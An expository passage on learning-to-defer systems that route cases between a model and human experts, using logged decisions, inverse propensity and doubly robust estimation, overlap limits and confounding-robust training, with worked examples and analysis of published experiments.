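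Joint training doesn't always reach the better team. In the printer example, every small step away from the two-stage solution lowers the team's reward. Fitting a few more new parts loses more on connection faults than it gains on jams, and sending a few more cases to the technicians loses slightly on both kinds of fault. The team has to make both changes together, and by a lot, before the reward rises above 0.70. Joint training that starts from a finished two-stage system would therefore stay there. Plain gradient ascent that starts with even odds on every choice does reach 0.7575 here, but that isn't guaranteed in a larger problem.

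A jointly trained model also depends on the experts it was trained to work with. If the technicians were unavailable, the model that always fits new parts would earn 0.45, while the two-stage model would still earn 0.70. An organisation that expects its experts to leave, or to be too busy at times, might reasonably accept slightly worse team performance in exchange for a model that works well without them.

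It is still unclear how large the advantage of joint training should be in general, even when every training case has a right answer. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems says in its project description, *Sample efficient learning of predictors that complement humans*, that researchers still lack a theoretical understanding of why joint training does better. The printer example illustrates one reason, that the model is too simple to handle all the cases, but it doesn't let us predict how much a particular network would gain.

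### Adding a prediction of the reward

One could also use the log to fit a predictor of each action's reward, which weighting does not do, and value the model by the predicted reward of its choices. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) call this the *direct method* in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*. It has little variance because it uses no weights. But the predictor learns mostly from the actions that humans favoured, so it can be badly wrong about the others, and nothing in the estimate corrects those errors.

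*Doubly robust* estimation starts from the prediction and uses the weights only to correct it. Let q(x, a) be the predicted reward for action a on case x, and q(x, m) the predicted reward for the model's choice, averaged over its actions if it chooses at random. Each row contributes

q(x, m) + w · (R − q(x, a))

where a is the recorded action. Suppose the predictor puts the success rate of a new part on a jam at 0.60, when it is really 0.70. For 100 jams, the first term adds up to 60. The predictor expected 12 successes from the 20 new parts in the log, and there were 14. The two extra successes, with a weight of 5, add 10. The estimate is 70/100 = 0.70, and the predictor's error has gone.

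If the propensities are wrong as well, some error remains. With an estimated propensity of 0.25 instead of 0.2, the weight is 4, the correction is 8 and the estimate is 0.68. With the same figures, the direct method gives 0.60 and inverse propensity weighting gives 0.56. Dudík and colleagues prove that the error is, on average over cases, the predictor's error multiplied by the relative error in the propensity. Here, the predictor's error is 0.1 and the relative error in the propensity is 1 − 0.2/0.25 = 0.2, so the product is 0.02. The method is called "doubly" robust because the product is zero if either error is zero everywhere.

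A product can be large when one of its factors is large. If the propensity estimate had been 0.05, the weight would be 20, the correction 40 and the estimate 1.00, which is three times as far from the truth as the uncorrected prediction. Dudík and colleagues therefore say that none of the three methods is best in all cases. Clipping is still useful because a propensity estimate that is much too low can make the result worse than no correction would.

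For a router, the gain in precision may matter as much as the protection against bias. With exact propensities and a predictor that is off by 0.1, the standard error on the 100 jams falls from 0.17 to 0.10. Even a perfect predictor would barely improve on that, because the correction still includes the chance variation in the outcomes of 20 repairs. The prediction also serves as a separate baseline for each case. With accurate predictions for both actions, the model that copies the logged actions scores 0.54, the technicians' actual success rate, instead of 1.20.

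Dudík and colleagues tested the three methods on nine public classification datasets. They turned each dataset into a log by picking one class at random for every case and recording only whether that class was right. The direct method had by far the largest bias. The doubly robust estimate had a smaller overall error than inverse propensity weighting, and it also produced more accurate classifiers. Because the random picks gave every class the same known propensity, these tests confirm the gain in precision but don't test the protection against wrong propensities, which rests on theory alone. That protection matters more for a log of human decisions, where the propensities are unknown.

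The theory also requires the predictor to be fitted on different rows from the ones it helps to evaluate. One can do this by splitting the log, as with the final check on a router. Dudík and colleagues relaxed this requirement when they trained their classifiers because they expected the dependence to be weak and thought people with little data would want to use all of it.

Put into the team objective, the formula changes only the model's share:

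d(x) · (R − C(x)) + (1 − d(x)) · [q(x, m) + w · (R − q(x, a))]

*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and De-Arteaga, 2023) also aims for this kind of protection. Its abstract, as revised in November 2025, describes the method as robust to misspecification in both the human behaviour model and the reward model. These correspond to h and q, so a doubly robust objective is the natural candidate, but the abstract doesn't name the estimator or state how much error the method tolerates. The formula above is exact on average if either h or q is right, and nearly exact if both are close, but there is no such guarantee when both are badly wrong. The formula also doesn't help if the technicians acted on information missing from the record, because h and q could then both describe the log perfectly and still give a wrong estimate of what the model's choices would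 achieve.

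## Measured gains with one human and with several

A log of past decisions can train a router but can't fully test it, because the log contains outcomes only for the actions that were taken. Inverse propensity weighting could estimate the team's reward, but errors in the propensities would distort the test in the same way as the training.

Gao and colleagues build their logs from datasets that include the correct labels. Each possible label becomes an action. For every training case, a human picks one label, and the log records the case, the label and a reward of 1 if the label is correct or 0 if it isn't. The learner is trained only on this log, without access to the full set of correct labels. Those labels are used in the test, where they make it possible to score any action the human or the model takes. In one example, a photograph shows a tree and a beach, and a worker has tagged it "beach"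 and "sea". The procedure draws one of the worker's tags at random and records a reward of 1 for "beach" or 0 for "sea".

### One human at a time

Two of the four datasets, Scene (2,407 images, six labels) and TMC (28,596 texts, 22 labels), had no human answers, so Gao and colleagues simulated three experts for each. The "forest" experts were random forests, each trained on a random 30% of the data and given all the right answers for it, and their accuracy varied from case to case. The "noisy" experts were right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, regardless of the case.

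The other two datasets contain answers from real crowd workers. In MLC, 18 workers labelled 695 images between them. In Focus, five workers each judged whether the same 1,000 passages from biomedical journals counted as science. Every deferral went to a randomly chosen expert or worker.

Asking a human cost 0.3, or three-tenths of a correct answer, on every dataset except Focus, where the cost varied. The total rewards on the test cases, after costs, were:

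| Data | Human | Model alone | Two-stage | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene, forest experts | 341.3 | 376.3 | 379.2 | 423.3 |
| Scene, noisy experts | 294.8 | 358.1 | 364.7 | 391.9 |
| TMC, forest experts | 4,919.5 | 5,543.7 | 5,642.9 | 5,736.1 |
| TMC, noisy experts | 3,435.1 | 4,438.1 | 4,361.5 | 4,513.6 |
| MLC, crowd workers | 53.8 | 66.5 | 77.1 | 79.2 |

The MLC test had about 104 images. The humans were right on about 82% of them and the model on 64%, but the humans' score was 53.8 after subtracting about 31 for their time. They scored below the model only because of this deduction. The joint team earned 12.7 more than the model. Routing images to humans without changing the model accounts for 10.6 of that gain. Joint training added the other 2.1, which was not statistically significant in the tests Gao and colleagues published in 2023.

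On Scene with forest experts, two-stage training gained only 2.9 over the model, while joint training gained 47. This is the best evidence in the table for fitting the model and router together. The difference between the two methods is statistically significant with both kinds of simulated expert.

On TMC with noisy experts, the two-stage team did 77 points worse than the model alone. The loss may not be real, because it amounts to less than one point per hundred texts and is smaller than the standard error of either total. If it is real, the router must have sent the experts texts that the model would have handled better after costs, since both use the same model. The joint team's lead over the model on TMC is also not significant with forest or noisy experts, although the 2021 paper describes the joint teams on the simulated data as significantly better than the model or the human alone.

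Two-stage training failed more clearly on Focus. When asking a worker was free, a random worker was right on an average of 250.3 of the 300 test passages, and the model on 231.2. The joint team scored 250.3, the same as the workers. The two-stage team scored 231.5, about 19 less than if it had sent every passage to a worker.

A likely cause is that the workers read the passages, whereas the model had only 292 numbers describing each one. Suppose these numbers can't separate science from other passages in some group, half of the group is science, and the workers are right 83% of the time. When a worker answered "science", that answer earned its reward 83% of the time. Inverse propensity weighting therefore estimates the value of always answering "science" at 0.83, though that rule would be right only half the time. By this estimate, the router gains nothing from asking a worker. But joint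 training relies on the same kind of estimate, so this doesn't explain why it did so much better.

### Choosing among several people

So far the router has chosen only between the model and whoever is free. Choosing a particular person requires predicting how well each person would do on the case, but the log records only the result from the person who handled it. Gao and colleagues therefore add a second propensity, the probability that the case would go to that person.

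Let e(j | x) be the probability that person j was assigned case x, and h(a | x, j) the probability that person j would then take action a. The router now has a probability d(j | x) for each person and d(model | x) for the model. A row in which person j took action a contributes

[d(j | x) / e(j | x)] · (R − C_j(x)) + d(model | x) · m(a | x) / [e(j | x) · h(a | x, j)] · R

where C_j(x) is the cost of that person's time.

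The first term works like the weights on actions. Suppose a help desk gave 75 of 100 paper jams to Ana, who fixed 36, and 25 to Ben, who fixed 18. Ben's assignment propensity is 0.25, so each of his successes counts as 4. If Ben had been given all 100 jams, he would have fixed an estimated 72, compared with the 54 that he and Ana fixed.

With several humans, the humans' share of the objective requires propensities and an assumption about missing information, neither of which was needed with a single human. If the dispatcher saved the easy jams for Ben and didn't record why, his 72% overstates his skill. Gao and colleagues assume that assignments depend only on what the record contains. This is true if cases go to people at random, in which case e is one divided by the number of people. It is also plausible if a company assigns complaints by type and records the type. Gao and Yin (2023), in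 *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams*, develop a version for records that leave out something relevant.

The second term, as printed, seems to contain a mistake. Ana's rows divided by 0.75 already represent all 100 jams, as do Ben's divided by 0.25, so adding them counts the model's reward twice. With a team of five, the formula would count it five times. Dropping e from the model's term removes the error. The router in the experiments doesn't seem to have overvalued the model this much, because it relied heavily on people when their cost was low. The code may differ from the printed formula, or another part of the training, such as the baseline, may have offset the excess.

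The method must also estimate each person's habits from only a share of the log. Gao and colleagues fit a single classifier that takes the person's identity as an extra input, rather than a separate classifier for each person. They expect the single classifier to work better when people decide in similar ways, because each person's decisions then help predict the others'.

Focus is a good test of choosing among people because all five workers judged every passage. They were right on 82%, 93%, 89%, 90% and 64% of the passages. In this table, the last column is calculated from worker 2's 93% and the other columns are measured:

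| Cost of asking | Model alone | Random worker | Joint, random worker | Joint, chosen worker | Always worker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 231.2 | 250.3 | 250.3 | 270.4 | 279 |
| 0.05 | 231.2 | 235.3 | 237.5 | 257.3 | 264 |
| 0.1 | 231.2 | 220.3 | 239.7 | 245.2 | 249 |
| 0.3 | 231.2 | 160.3 | 230.3 | 229.8 | 189 |
| 0.5 | 231.2 | 100.3 | 231.2 | 230.3 | 129 |

At zero cost, choosing the worker raised the joint team's reward from 250.3 to 270.4. The gain shrank as the cost rose and disappeared at a cost of 0.3, where even worker 2 yielded less reward per passage than the model. At that cost, both routers sent the passages to the model.

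With random workers, the joint team earned slightly more at a cost of 0.1 than at 0.05. A perfectly trained team could never do this, because it could use the routing from 0.1 at 0.05 and earn at least as much. The difference is within chance error, but it illustrates that training doesn't always find the best team.

The gain from choosing seems to come more from avoiding bad workers than from matching workers to passages. The router never used worker 5, who was right only 64% of the time. Picking at random among the other four would have scored about 265 at zero cost, achieving three-quarters of the gain. Always asking worker 2 would have scored about 279, more than the router, and would also have beaten the router at costs of 0.05 and 0.1. The experiments didn't include this rule.

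The log had about 140 decisions per worker, too few to be sure that worker 2 was better than worker 4, who was right 90% of the time. But someone who picked worker 4 by mistake would still have scored 270, about the same as the router. A real organisation may not be able to send everything to one person, in which case a router that spreads the work would be more useful than this comparison suggests.

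The simulations are consistent with this reading. On TMC with noisy experts, choosing among the experts raised the joint team's reward from 4,513.6 to 4,935.1. Those experts differ only in overall accuracy, so the router just had to find the best one. The forest experts were trained the same way on random parts of the same data, so they probably had similar skills. Choosing among them gained 2.1 points on Scene and 51.7 on TMC, but neither gain was significant.

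In another simulation, Gao and colleagues drew five people's accuracies at random between 70% and 100% and their costs between 0 and 0.4. Over 100 repetitions, the router tended to send more cases to the people with the highest accuracy minus cost. Gao and colleagues suggest that a manager could raise the nominal cost of an overworked expert to shift some cases to other people.

### Better models leave less to gain

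Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the MLC model, measured by its hidden units, the small processing elements between a network's input and output. The cost of asking was 0.3 throughout:

| Hidden units | Model alone | Two-stage | Joint | Joint minus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.5 | 77.1 | 79.2 | 12.7 |
| 2, with a non-linear step | 66.9 | 75.9 | 77.7 | 10.8 |
| 8 | 77.7 | 86.3 | 86.4 | 8.7 |

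The top row is the main MLC result, so it came from a network with two hidden units. Adding six hidden units improved the model by 11.2, almost as much as adding the humans had. The team still gained 8.7 with the larger model, but the advantage of joint over two-stage training fell from 2.1 to 0.1.

The gain shrank because the better model made fewer mistakes for humans to correct. At a cost of 0.3, each mistake a human corrects adds 0.7 to the gain. The smallest model made about 38 mistakes on the 104 test images, so perfect routing could have gained at most 26. The two-stage router gained 10.6, or 40% of that. The largest model made about 27 mistakes, so the limit was about 19, and the router gained 8.6, or 46%. Routing was therefore at least as effective with the larger model.

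There is also a general reason to expect better models to need humans less. If the record contains everything relevant, the best action for that record earns at least as much as humans do on average, because their average reward is an average over the actions they take. For example, the printer technicians fixed 54% of paper jams, but always fitting a new part would have fixed 70%. A model that has learned the best action for every such record therefore never needs a human, even a free one. Humans can still help when the model hasn't learned the best action, because it is too small or has too little data, or when they know something the record doesn't contain.

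Weighted estimates can't capture the benefit of humans' extra knowledge. They are based on the rewards that followed each action, regardless of what the humans knew when they chose it, so the best action looks at least as good as asking a human. When the model is flexible, a router trained on these estimates may send too few decisions to humans.

Two tests that Gao and colleagues added in 2023 fit this pattern. In both, asking a human carried no penalty. One used a standard image network, ResNet-18, and CIFAR-10H, the photographs labelled by crowdworkers on which Mozannar and Sontag had tested their method. Of 3,000 test photographs, the workers classified 2,739 correctly, the model 2,780 and the joint team 2,779. The other test used 1,471 Twitter posts that workers had checked for hate speech or offensive language. The two-stage team's reward was identical to the model's for all three sizes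 of training set, which suggests that the router sent no posts to humans. The jointly trained team did no better than the model on average. The teams in these tests improved noticeably only when Gao and colleagues added an assumption about actions that the humans never took.

In the 2025 revision of *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao and colleagues attribute the gains to differences between human and model behaviour, and report that sending only a small fraction of cases to humans is enough for a substantial improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is right on 90% of cases, and that the router can find a 5% subset on which the model is right only half the time and a human is right 90% of the time. Sending those cases to the human raises the team's accuracy by two points, whereas sending a random 5% to someone who is right 90% of the time would gain nothing.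 So a small fraction suffices only if the router can find the right cases and the model is good at the rest. On Focus, where the workers were generally better than the model and there was no penalty for asking them, the joint team had to rely on them heavily to match their score.

### Limits of tests on converted datasets

Converting a labelled dataset makes scoring possible, but it can also make the problem easier than a real one. Focus is a yes-or-no task, so you can deduce the right answer from each row of its log, which also records the human's answer. Standard learning to defer requires only those two answers, but Gao and colleagues didn't compare their method with a standard one trained on the deduced answers. A hospital couldn't deduce the best treatment this way, and the datasets with more labels are closer to a real log.

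The labels treated as correct can be doubtful too. In the Twitter data, all annotators agreed on the label for only 26% of the posts marked as hate speech. Gao and colleagues call these labels questionable, which is partly why they ran the test on photographs.

The researchers also chose the costs instead of measuring them. They set the cost at 0.05 for the main Focus result because the human and the model complement each other at that value, and gave a similar reason for using 0.3 on the simulated data. The results are therefore evidence that the method can exploit complementarity where it exists. They don't show how often a hospital or a lender would find it, because that depends on what its experts cost and how good they are, and crowd workers labelling photographs are a weak guide to either.

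Most of the models and some of the datasets were also small. The MLC log had about 590 training images, and all the models were three-layer networks except those used on the photographs. Each repetition split the same dataset into new training and test sets, so the reported standard errors probably understate how much the results would vary with fresh data.

None of these experiments used a router to assign live decisions. The crowd workers answered before any router existed, so routing couldn't affect their answers. In a working system, getting only the difficult cases could tire or discourage people, or give them practice, and their past decisions would then be a poor guide to how well they decide now.

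## Actions the humans never took

Suppose a lender has refused every applicant under 21 for ten years. The lender's records would be the same whether 90% of them would have repaid a loan or only 10%, because none of them received one. But the right decision would be to lend to them in the first case and refuse them in the second.

A method that learns from these records alone must treat young applicants the same way in both worlds. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 1, lending to them earns 0.8 per applicant in the first world and loses 0.8 in the second. Always lending therefore falls 0.8 short of the best rule in the second world, and always refusing falls 0.8 short in the first. Lending to a random half limits the shortfall to 0.4 in both worlds, and no rule learned from these records can guarantee a smaller shortfall, even with another ten years of refusals to learn from.

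Overlap is the condition that humans sometimes took each action on each kind of case. It fails when they never took an action on some kind of case, and the data then provide no estimate of that action's outcome for those cases. If they took the action one time in fifty, the estimate is noisy, but more data would improve it.

### Why an untried action counts as zero

Inverse propensity weighting divides by the propensity h(a | x), which is impossible when h is zero. The weighted average therefore covers only the actions that humans sometimes took. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the estimate is off by

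bias = − average over cases of [sum over untried actions of m(a | x) · R(x, a)]

where m(a | x) is the model's probability of taking the action and R(x, a) is the action's average reward. Suppose that in 20% of cases the model puts a probability of 0.5 on an untried action worth 0.8. The bias is −0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.08, so a model worth 0.70 seems to be worth 0.62, however long the log.

An untried action has no rows, so it adds nothing to the total, but its cases still count when the total is divided by the number of cases. The estimator thus values the action at zero, and the effect depends on what zero means. Suppose technicians always reset printers with a certain fault, and 90% of the resets work:

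| Scoring | Reset | New part (never tried) | Apparent best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: 1 if the printer works, 0 if not | 0.9 | 0 | Reset |
| Loss: 0 if the printer works, 1 if not | 0.1 | 0 | New part |

A score of zero makes the new part look as bad as possible when the learner maximises rewards and as good as possible when it minimises losses. A router choosing between the technicians and a model that always fits new parts would use the technicians in the first case and the model in the second.

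In one test, Sachdeva and colleagues shifted the rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0, which made the plain weighted estimator perform much worse. They also show that, even with an infinite log, a learner can end up with a rule worth −0.7 when one worth −0.1 is available, if the worse rule puts a probability of at least 0.6 on untried actions.

Two of the refinements to weighting replace the zero with another guess. A baseline of 0.6, for example, assigns a reward of 0.6 to every untried action. Doubly robust estimation uses the predicted reward. The data has no rows for untried actions that could correct this prediction, so all of its error carries into the estimate.

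### Staying within the log

The average weight shows how much a rule relies on untried actions. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the average weight and the rule's average probability of taking an untried action add up to one, apart from chance variation. The model above takes an untried action in 10% of cases, so its weights average 0.9. This check needs accurate propensities and rows that weren't used in training, because a model that memorises the log also changes the average.

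Sachdeva and colleagues compared several remedies on photographs and credit-card data. Forbidding untried actions worked poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best action. Limiting the total probability of untried actions worked well on both datasets, as did doubly robust estimation. When the researchers gave the reward predictor fewer features, doubly robust estimation got worse, while the limit was unaffected because it doesn't use a predictor.

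Other methods need less overlap. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) shows that a cautious learner can do well if the log covers the actions of the best rule, even if it doesn't cover every action. The lender can't check that condition, because it doesn't know whether the best rule would lend to young applicants. *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2023) drops the overlap condition and studies policies that choose partly at random. A lender can evaluate such a policy from the log if the policy shifts past practice only slightly, but the evaluation won't show what would happen if the lender reversed a blanket refusal.

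A simpler option is for the router to leave a case with the humans whenever the model would take an action they never tried. The estimate of the humans' value uses no weights, so it doesn't depend on overlap. The team then does no worse on these cases than the humans did before, but it can't find out whether the humans were wrong.

### Reading agreement as evidence

To go further, the learner needs an assumption from outside the log. De-Arteaga and colleagues assume that when experts nearly always make the same decision on a kind of case, they are probably right. The log records every decision, even when it lacks the outcome, so their method first trains a classifier to predict the human decision. If the predicted chance of a decision that would reveal the outcome is below some limit, such as 5%, the method adds the case to the training data and treats the experts' judgement as the outcome.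 In the lender example, the method would record that every young applicant would have defaulted.

The assumption is more plausible for some kinds of agreement than for others. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of defendants who are ineligible for bail, such as some people arrested for murder in New Hampshire. But judges would all detain these defendants even if they thought them harmless, so agreement that follows from a legal rule is weak evidence of what the defendants would have done if released.

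The researchers tested the method on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decided which referrals to investigate, and the model predicted whether the child would be placed outside the home within two years. Adding the cases that workers confidently screened out didn't change overall performance, probably because there were few of them. In a second test, the researchers altered the data so that workers confidently screened out many more calls and were always right to do so. The method then helped considerably, as one would expect, since the altered data made its assumption true. The model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on the screened-out calls, and tests limited to investigated calls didn't reveal this.

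Usually only one worker handles each call, so nobody can observe agreement directly. The later version, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, instead estimates how much each worker's past decisions influence the prediction for a call. This helps to distinguish predictions that many workers support from those that depend on a few. The model then learns from the workers' decisions where they seem consistent and from recorded outcomes elsewhere. On the hotline data, this helped it identify high-risk calls that workers had recognised but that the placement records didn't fully capture.

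### Adding agreement to the team objective

Gao and colleagues bring the same idea into the training of a router and a model. If humans always took action a on a kind of case and never took the alternative a′, the model's share for that row becomes

m(a | x) · R + m(a′ | x) · r_low

where r_low is the lower of the two possible rewards. The human's share stays the same.

The method is limited to two actions and two possible rewards. With five actions, agreement among the humans on one doesn't show how the other four compare with each other. With profits as rewards, agreement doesn't show how much worse the alternatives are. Even with two actions and two rewards, the formula can underestimate the action the humans never took. If a reset works 60% of the time and a new part would work 50% of the time, technicians are right to always reset, but the formula treats the new part as if it would always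 fail.

If the lower reward is zero, the added term is also zero and the formula is the same as plain weighting. In the simulation, however, a right action earned 0.5 and a wrong one lost 0.5, and the results for the Twitter posts are consistent with the same scoring. For the photographs labelled by crowdworkers, the average rewards fit a scoring of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If so, the workers' total reward of 2,739 on 3,000 photographs means they classified about 2,870 correctly.

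The total rewards, with no charge for asking a human, were:

| Test | Model alone | Model, using agreement | Joint team | Joint team, using agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, humans consistent on 20% of cases | −699 | −661 | 131 | 1,723 |
| Simulation, humans consistent on 50% of cases | −1,021 | −672 | −1,008 | 2,417 |
| Twitter posts | 76.4 | 104.0 | 76.4 | 102.8 |
| Photographs | 2,780 | 2,808 | 2,779 | 2,819 |

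On the Twitter posts, the model improved as much as the team did, so the gain came from a better model, not better routing. On the photographs, the team's accuracy rose from about 96.3% to 97.0%, assuming ±1 scoring. That test had ten classes, and the two-action formula doesn't explain how the method handled the other nine.

The gains in the simulation are much larger but hard to interpret. According to the published description, humans who were consistent on 20% of the 10,000 test cases were right on those cases and no better than a coin toss on the rest. They should therefore have scored about +1,000, but their reported score is −994. The simulation does show that more data doesn't replace the assumption. Increasing the training set from 300 to 2,000 cases didn't steadily improve the plain joint team, and at every size it stayed far behind the team that used agreement.

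### When humans share an error

Gao and colleagues checked whether people were more accurate when they agreed. On the 463 Twitter posts where the estimated propensity was most extreme, the average reward was 0.478 out of a possible 0.5, so about 98% of the answers were right. On the 132 posts where people were most evenly divided, about 54% were right. People made almost no errors on the 4,308 photographs with the most agreement.

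This is good evidence for photographs of cats and lorries, but weaker evidence for hate speech, because the "right" answers there also came from human annotators. If both groups misread a dialect as abusive, the test would score their shared mistake as correct.

Gao and colleagues prove that, with exact propensities and enough data, the error in the model's estimated value is at most the share of cases on which consistent humans are wrong, multiplied by the difference between the two rewards. If they are wrong on 5% of cases and the rewards are one point apart, the estimate is off by no more than 0.05. But this is an average, and the error for one group can be large. If young people make up 5% of applicants and would all repay, the method could still reject every one of them within this limit.

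In another simulation, the team that used agreement scored 608 even when the humans were wrong on half of the supposedly consistent cases, compared with −207 for the team that didn't. But those mistakes were spread evenly rather than concentrated in a recognisable group. If every expert wrongly screened out all women, for example, the method would record all of them as low-risk, and the model would learn the experts' mistake.

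No test on the original log can rule out this kind of error, because the outcomes that would expose it are missing. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using their method as a warning when it is unclear whether agreement reflects expertise. An analyst can train one model on the observed outcomes and another on the human decisions, then compare them on the cases that humans confidently refused. If the models disagree, at least one is wrong, and someone should investigate before relying on either. If they agree, the humans may still be wrong, because the outcome model extrapolates from people who got loans to people who didn't.

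For the lender, trusting the humans' agreement means assuming that only 10% of young applicants would repay. If 90% actually would, the system still refuses them and never collects the repayment data that would reveal the error. Under this assumption, the model can at best match the humans on cases where they always agree, so routing those cases to it saves the humans' time but can't improve the decisions.

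### Sending unfamiliar cases to humans

A log can also contain no examples of some kinds of case. The model and the router both have to extrapolate to such cases, so the router may not detect that the model is unreliable on them. Gao and colleagues add a detector that learns a boundary around the training cases. Any new case outside the boundary goes to a human, even if the router would have sent it to the model. Training is otherwise unchanged. After the system has been in use for a while, its operators can adjust the boundary to maximise the estimated team reward on a small set of recent cases.

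They tested the detector in three settings where the training and test cases differed:

| Training and test cases | Human | Model alone | Joint team | Joint team with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, smallest shift | 1,821 | 5,090 | 5,322 | 5,253 |
| Simulation, largest shift | 1,821 | 2,555 | 2,654 | 2,978 |
| Street-number photographs, then handwritten digits | 34,835 | 30,098 | 35,109 | 35,120 |
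| Handwritten digits, then street-number photographs | 43,066 | 6,083 | 19,912 | 43,066 |
| Biomedical passages (Focus), 30% used for training | 425.0 | 346.8 | 326.7 | 425.0 |

The detector made little difference when the model performed well on the new cases, and its gains in the simulation weren't statistically significant. It helped most when a model trained on neat handwritten digits was tested on photographs of street numbers, where the model's accuracy was no better than chance. In that test and the one with the Focus passages, the system with the detector sent every case to the humans, so its results matched theirs.

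That is useful, but it doesn't show that the detector can pick out a few strange cases and leave the rest to the model. On Focus, the researchers also used 150 passages to set the boundary. A manager who compared the workers' results with the model's on those passages might have reached the same decision without a detector.

The approach assumes that humans handle unfamiliar cases better than the model does. Gao and colleagues cite evidence that four-year-olds can recognise altered images better than a leading image classifier, but in their tests on digits they gave the simulated humans the same accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images. The Focus workers were real, but the researchers split the passages using the numerical features given to the model, so the test passages were probably no less familiar to the workers than the others. A doctor facing a new disease might do much worse than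 usual, and the detector would still send her the case.

This detector would also miss the lender's problem. Young applicants appear throughout the log, so they look familiar, and only their repayments are missing. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention deferring cases whose outcomes past decisions would have hidden, which would flag these applicants. But the loan officers who received them would presumably refuse them again, and someone has to lend to a few of them to learn whether they repay. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, limit such exploration to the actions that the log lacks and use the log to choose among the others.

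## Information the human had and the record lacks

A log with many examples of every action can still be misleading if the humans chose between actions for reasons that weren't recorded. Those reasons are often what make a human worth consulting. If the record contains everything that guided the human, a model that has learned the best action for each record does at least as well alone, because the human's average reward on a record is an average over the actions' rewards and can't exceed the best one.

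Sometimes the human can see something that the record lacks. A doctor who notices which patients will respond to a drug can do better than any rule based on the record alone by giving it only to them. But the drug will then look more effective in the record than it would be if every patient took it. Statisticians call it *hidden confounding* when the past decision-maker used information that affects the outcome and is missing from the record.

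Confounding by unrecorded information has misled doctors on a large scale. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, describe the case of hormone replacement therapy, which many women took after menopause partly because records suggested that it protected the heart. In one large observational study, women on the therapy had 40 to 50% less coronary heart disease. A randomised trial ran alongside that study, and its organisers had to stop the hormone arm early because heart disease there was dangerously high. Prescriptions then fell by 80%. The bias can also make a treatment look worse than it is, as when doctors reserve a drug for their sickest patients.

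### A doctor who knows more than the log

Gao and Yin (2025), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, a revision of their 2023 paper, give a small example in which lower outcomes are better. The following invented patients reproduce their figures. All of them have the same record, but they belong to two types that only the doctor can tell apart, and she judges the type correctly four times out of five:

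| Hidden type | Outcome with the drug | Outcome without it | Doctor gives the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the drug (half) | −2 | 0 | 80% of the time |
| Doesn't respond (half) | 0 | −1 | 20% of the time |

The doctor's patients average −1.2, where lower is better. Giving everyone the drug would average −1.0 and giving it to nobody −0.5, so she does better than any rule that uses only the record. But 80% of the patients who got the drug were responders, so their average in the log is −1.6. If a router uses that average to predict the result of giving everyone the drug, it will compare −1.6 with the doctor's −1.2 and assign these patients to a model that gives everyone the drug. This makes the average outcome worse by 0.2. No treatment rule could reach −1.6, since even a doctor who never mistook a patient's type would average only −1.5.

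### A limit on hidden influence

Learning from such a log requires some limit on how strongly the hidden information influenced the humans. Most of the research uses the *marginal sensitivity model*, which Tan introduced in 2006. It compares two sets of odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). One is the odds that the human takes an action given the record x, which we can estimate. The other is the odds given both x and the hidden information u, which we can't. The model assumes that, for every case,

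1/Γ ≤ (odds given x and u) / (odds given x) ≤ Γ

The analyst chooses the number Γ (gamma). Setting Γ to 1 assumes that hidden information did not affect the choice, so the log can be used without correcting for it. Setting Γ to 2 assumes that hidden information at most doubled or halved the odds of that choice.

A limit on the odds is also a limit on the weights in inverse propensity weighting. If h is the propensity estimated from the record, the true weight lies between

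1 + (1/h − 1)/Γ and 1 + (1/h − 1) · Γ

For example, suppose we estimate from a help desk's records that a technician has a 20% chance of fitting a new part, which gives a weight of 5. With Γ = 2, the true chance could be anywhere from 11% to 33%, and the true weight from 3 to 9. More data would make the 20% estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow this range.

In the drug example, the record gives even odds of treatment. The real odds are 4 to 1 for responders and 1 to 4 for the others, so Γ is 4. The next table varies how often the doctor judges the type correctly:

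| Doctor is right about the type | Γ | Doctor's average | Drug for everyone, from the log | Drug for everyone, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −0.75 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 80% | 4 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 19 | −1.425 | −1.9 | −1.0 |

Estimates from the log are accurate when the doctor is guessing and most misleading when her judgment is most useful. In every row, they make the drug-for-everyone rule look better than the doctor, because the weighted estimate for the best action is never worse than the human's average. If she were always right, the odds would be infinite, so no value of Γ would be large enough.

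### Routing on the worst case

Gao and Yin put the range of weights into the team objective. Let Y be the recorded outcome, with lower values better, and W the unknown true weight. With d(x) again the router's probability of deferring, m the model's probabilities and C(x) the cost of the human's time, each row contributes

d(x) · (Y + C(x)) + (1 − d(x)) · m(a | x) · W · Y

The method searches for the router and model that minimize the total under the worst-case weights in the range. The human's share contains no weights, so Γ doesn't affect it.

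In the drug example, Γ = 4 allows weights from 1.25 to 5. Half the patients got the drug and they averaged −1.6, so with a weight of W, the estimated value of giving everyone the drug is 0.5 × (−1.6) × W = −0.8W. Taking the log at face value means W = 2, which gives −1.6. The least favourable weight, 1.25, gives −1.0. That is worse than the doctor's −1.2, so the router correctly sends these patients to her. The most favourable weight, 5, gives −4, which is impossible because no patient can score below −2, but the router uses only the least favourable weight.

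The method also guarantees improvement in the sense that the team it selects can't have a worse worst case than the human working alone. This is because the router could send every case to the human, and the estimated value of doing so doesn't depend on the weights. If the true weights lie within the range, the team's real performance is also no worse than the human's, apart from chance error. That error shrinks as the log grows and is larger for more flexible models and routers.

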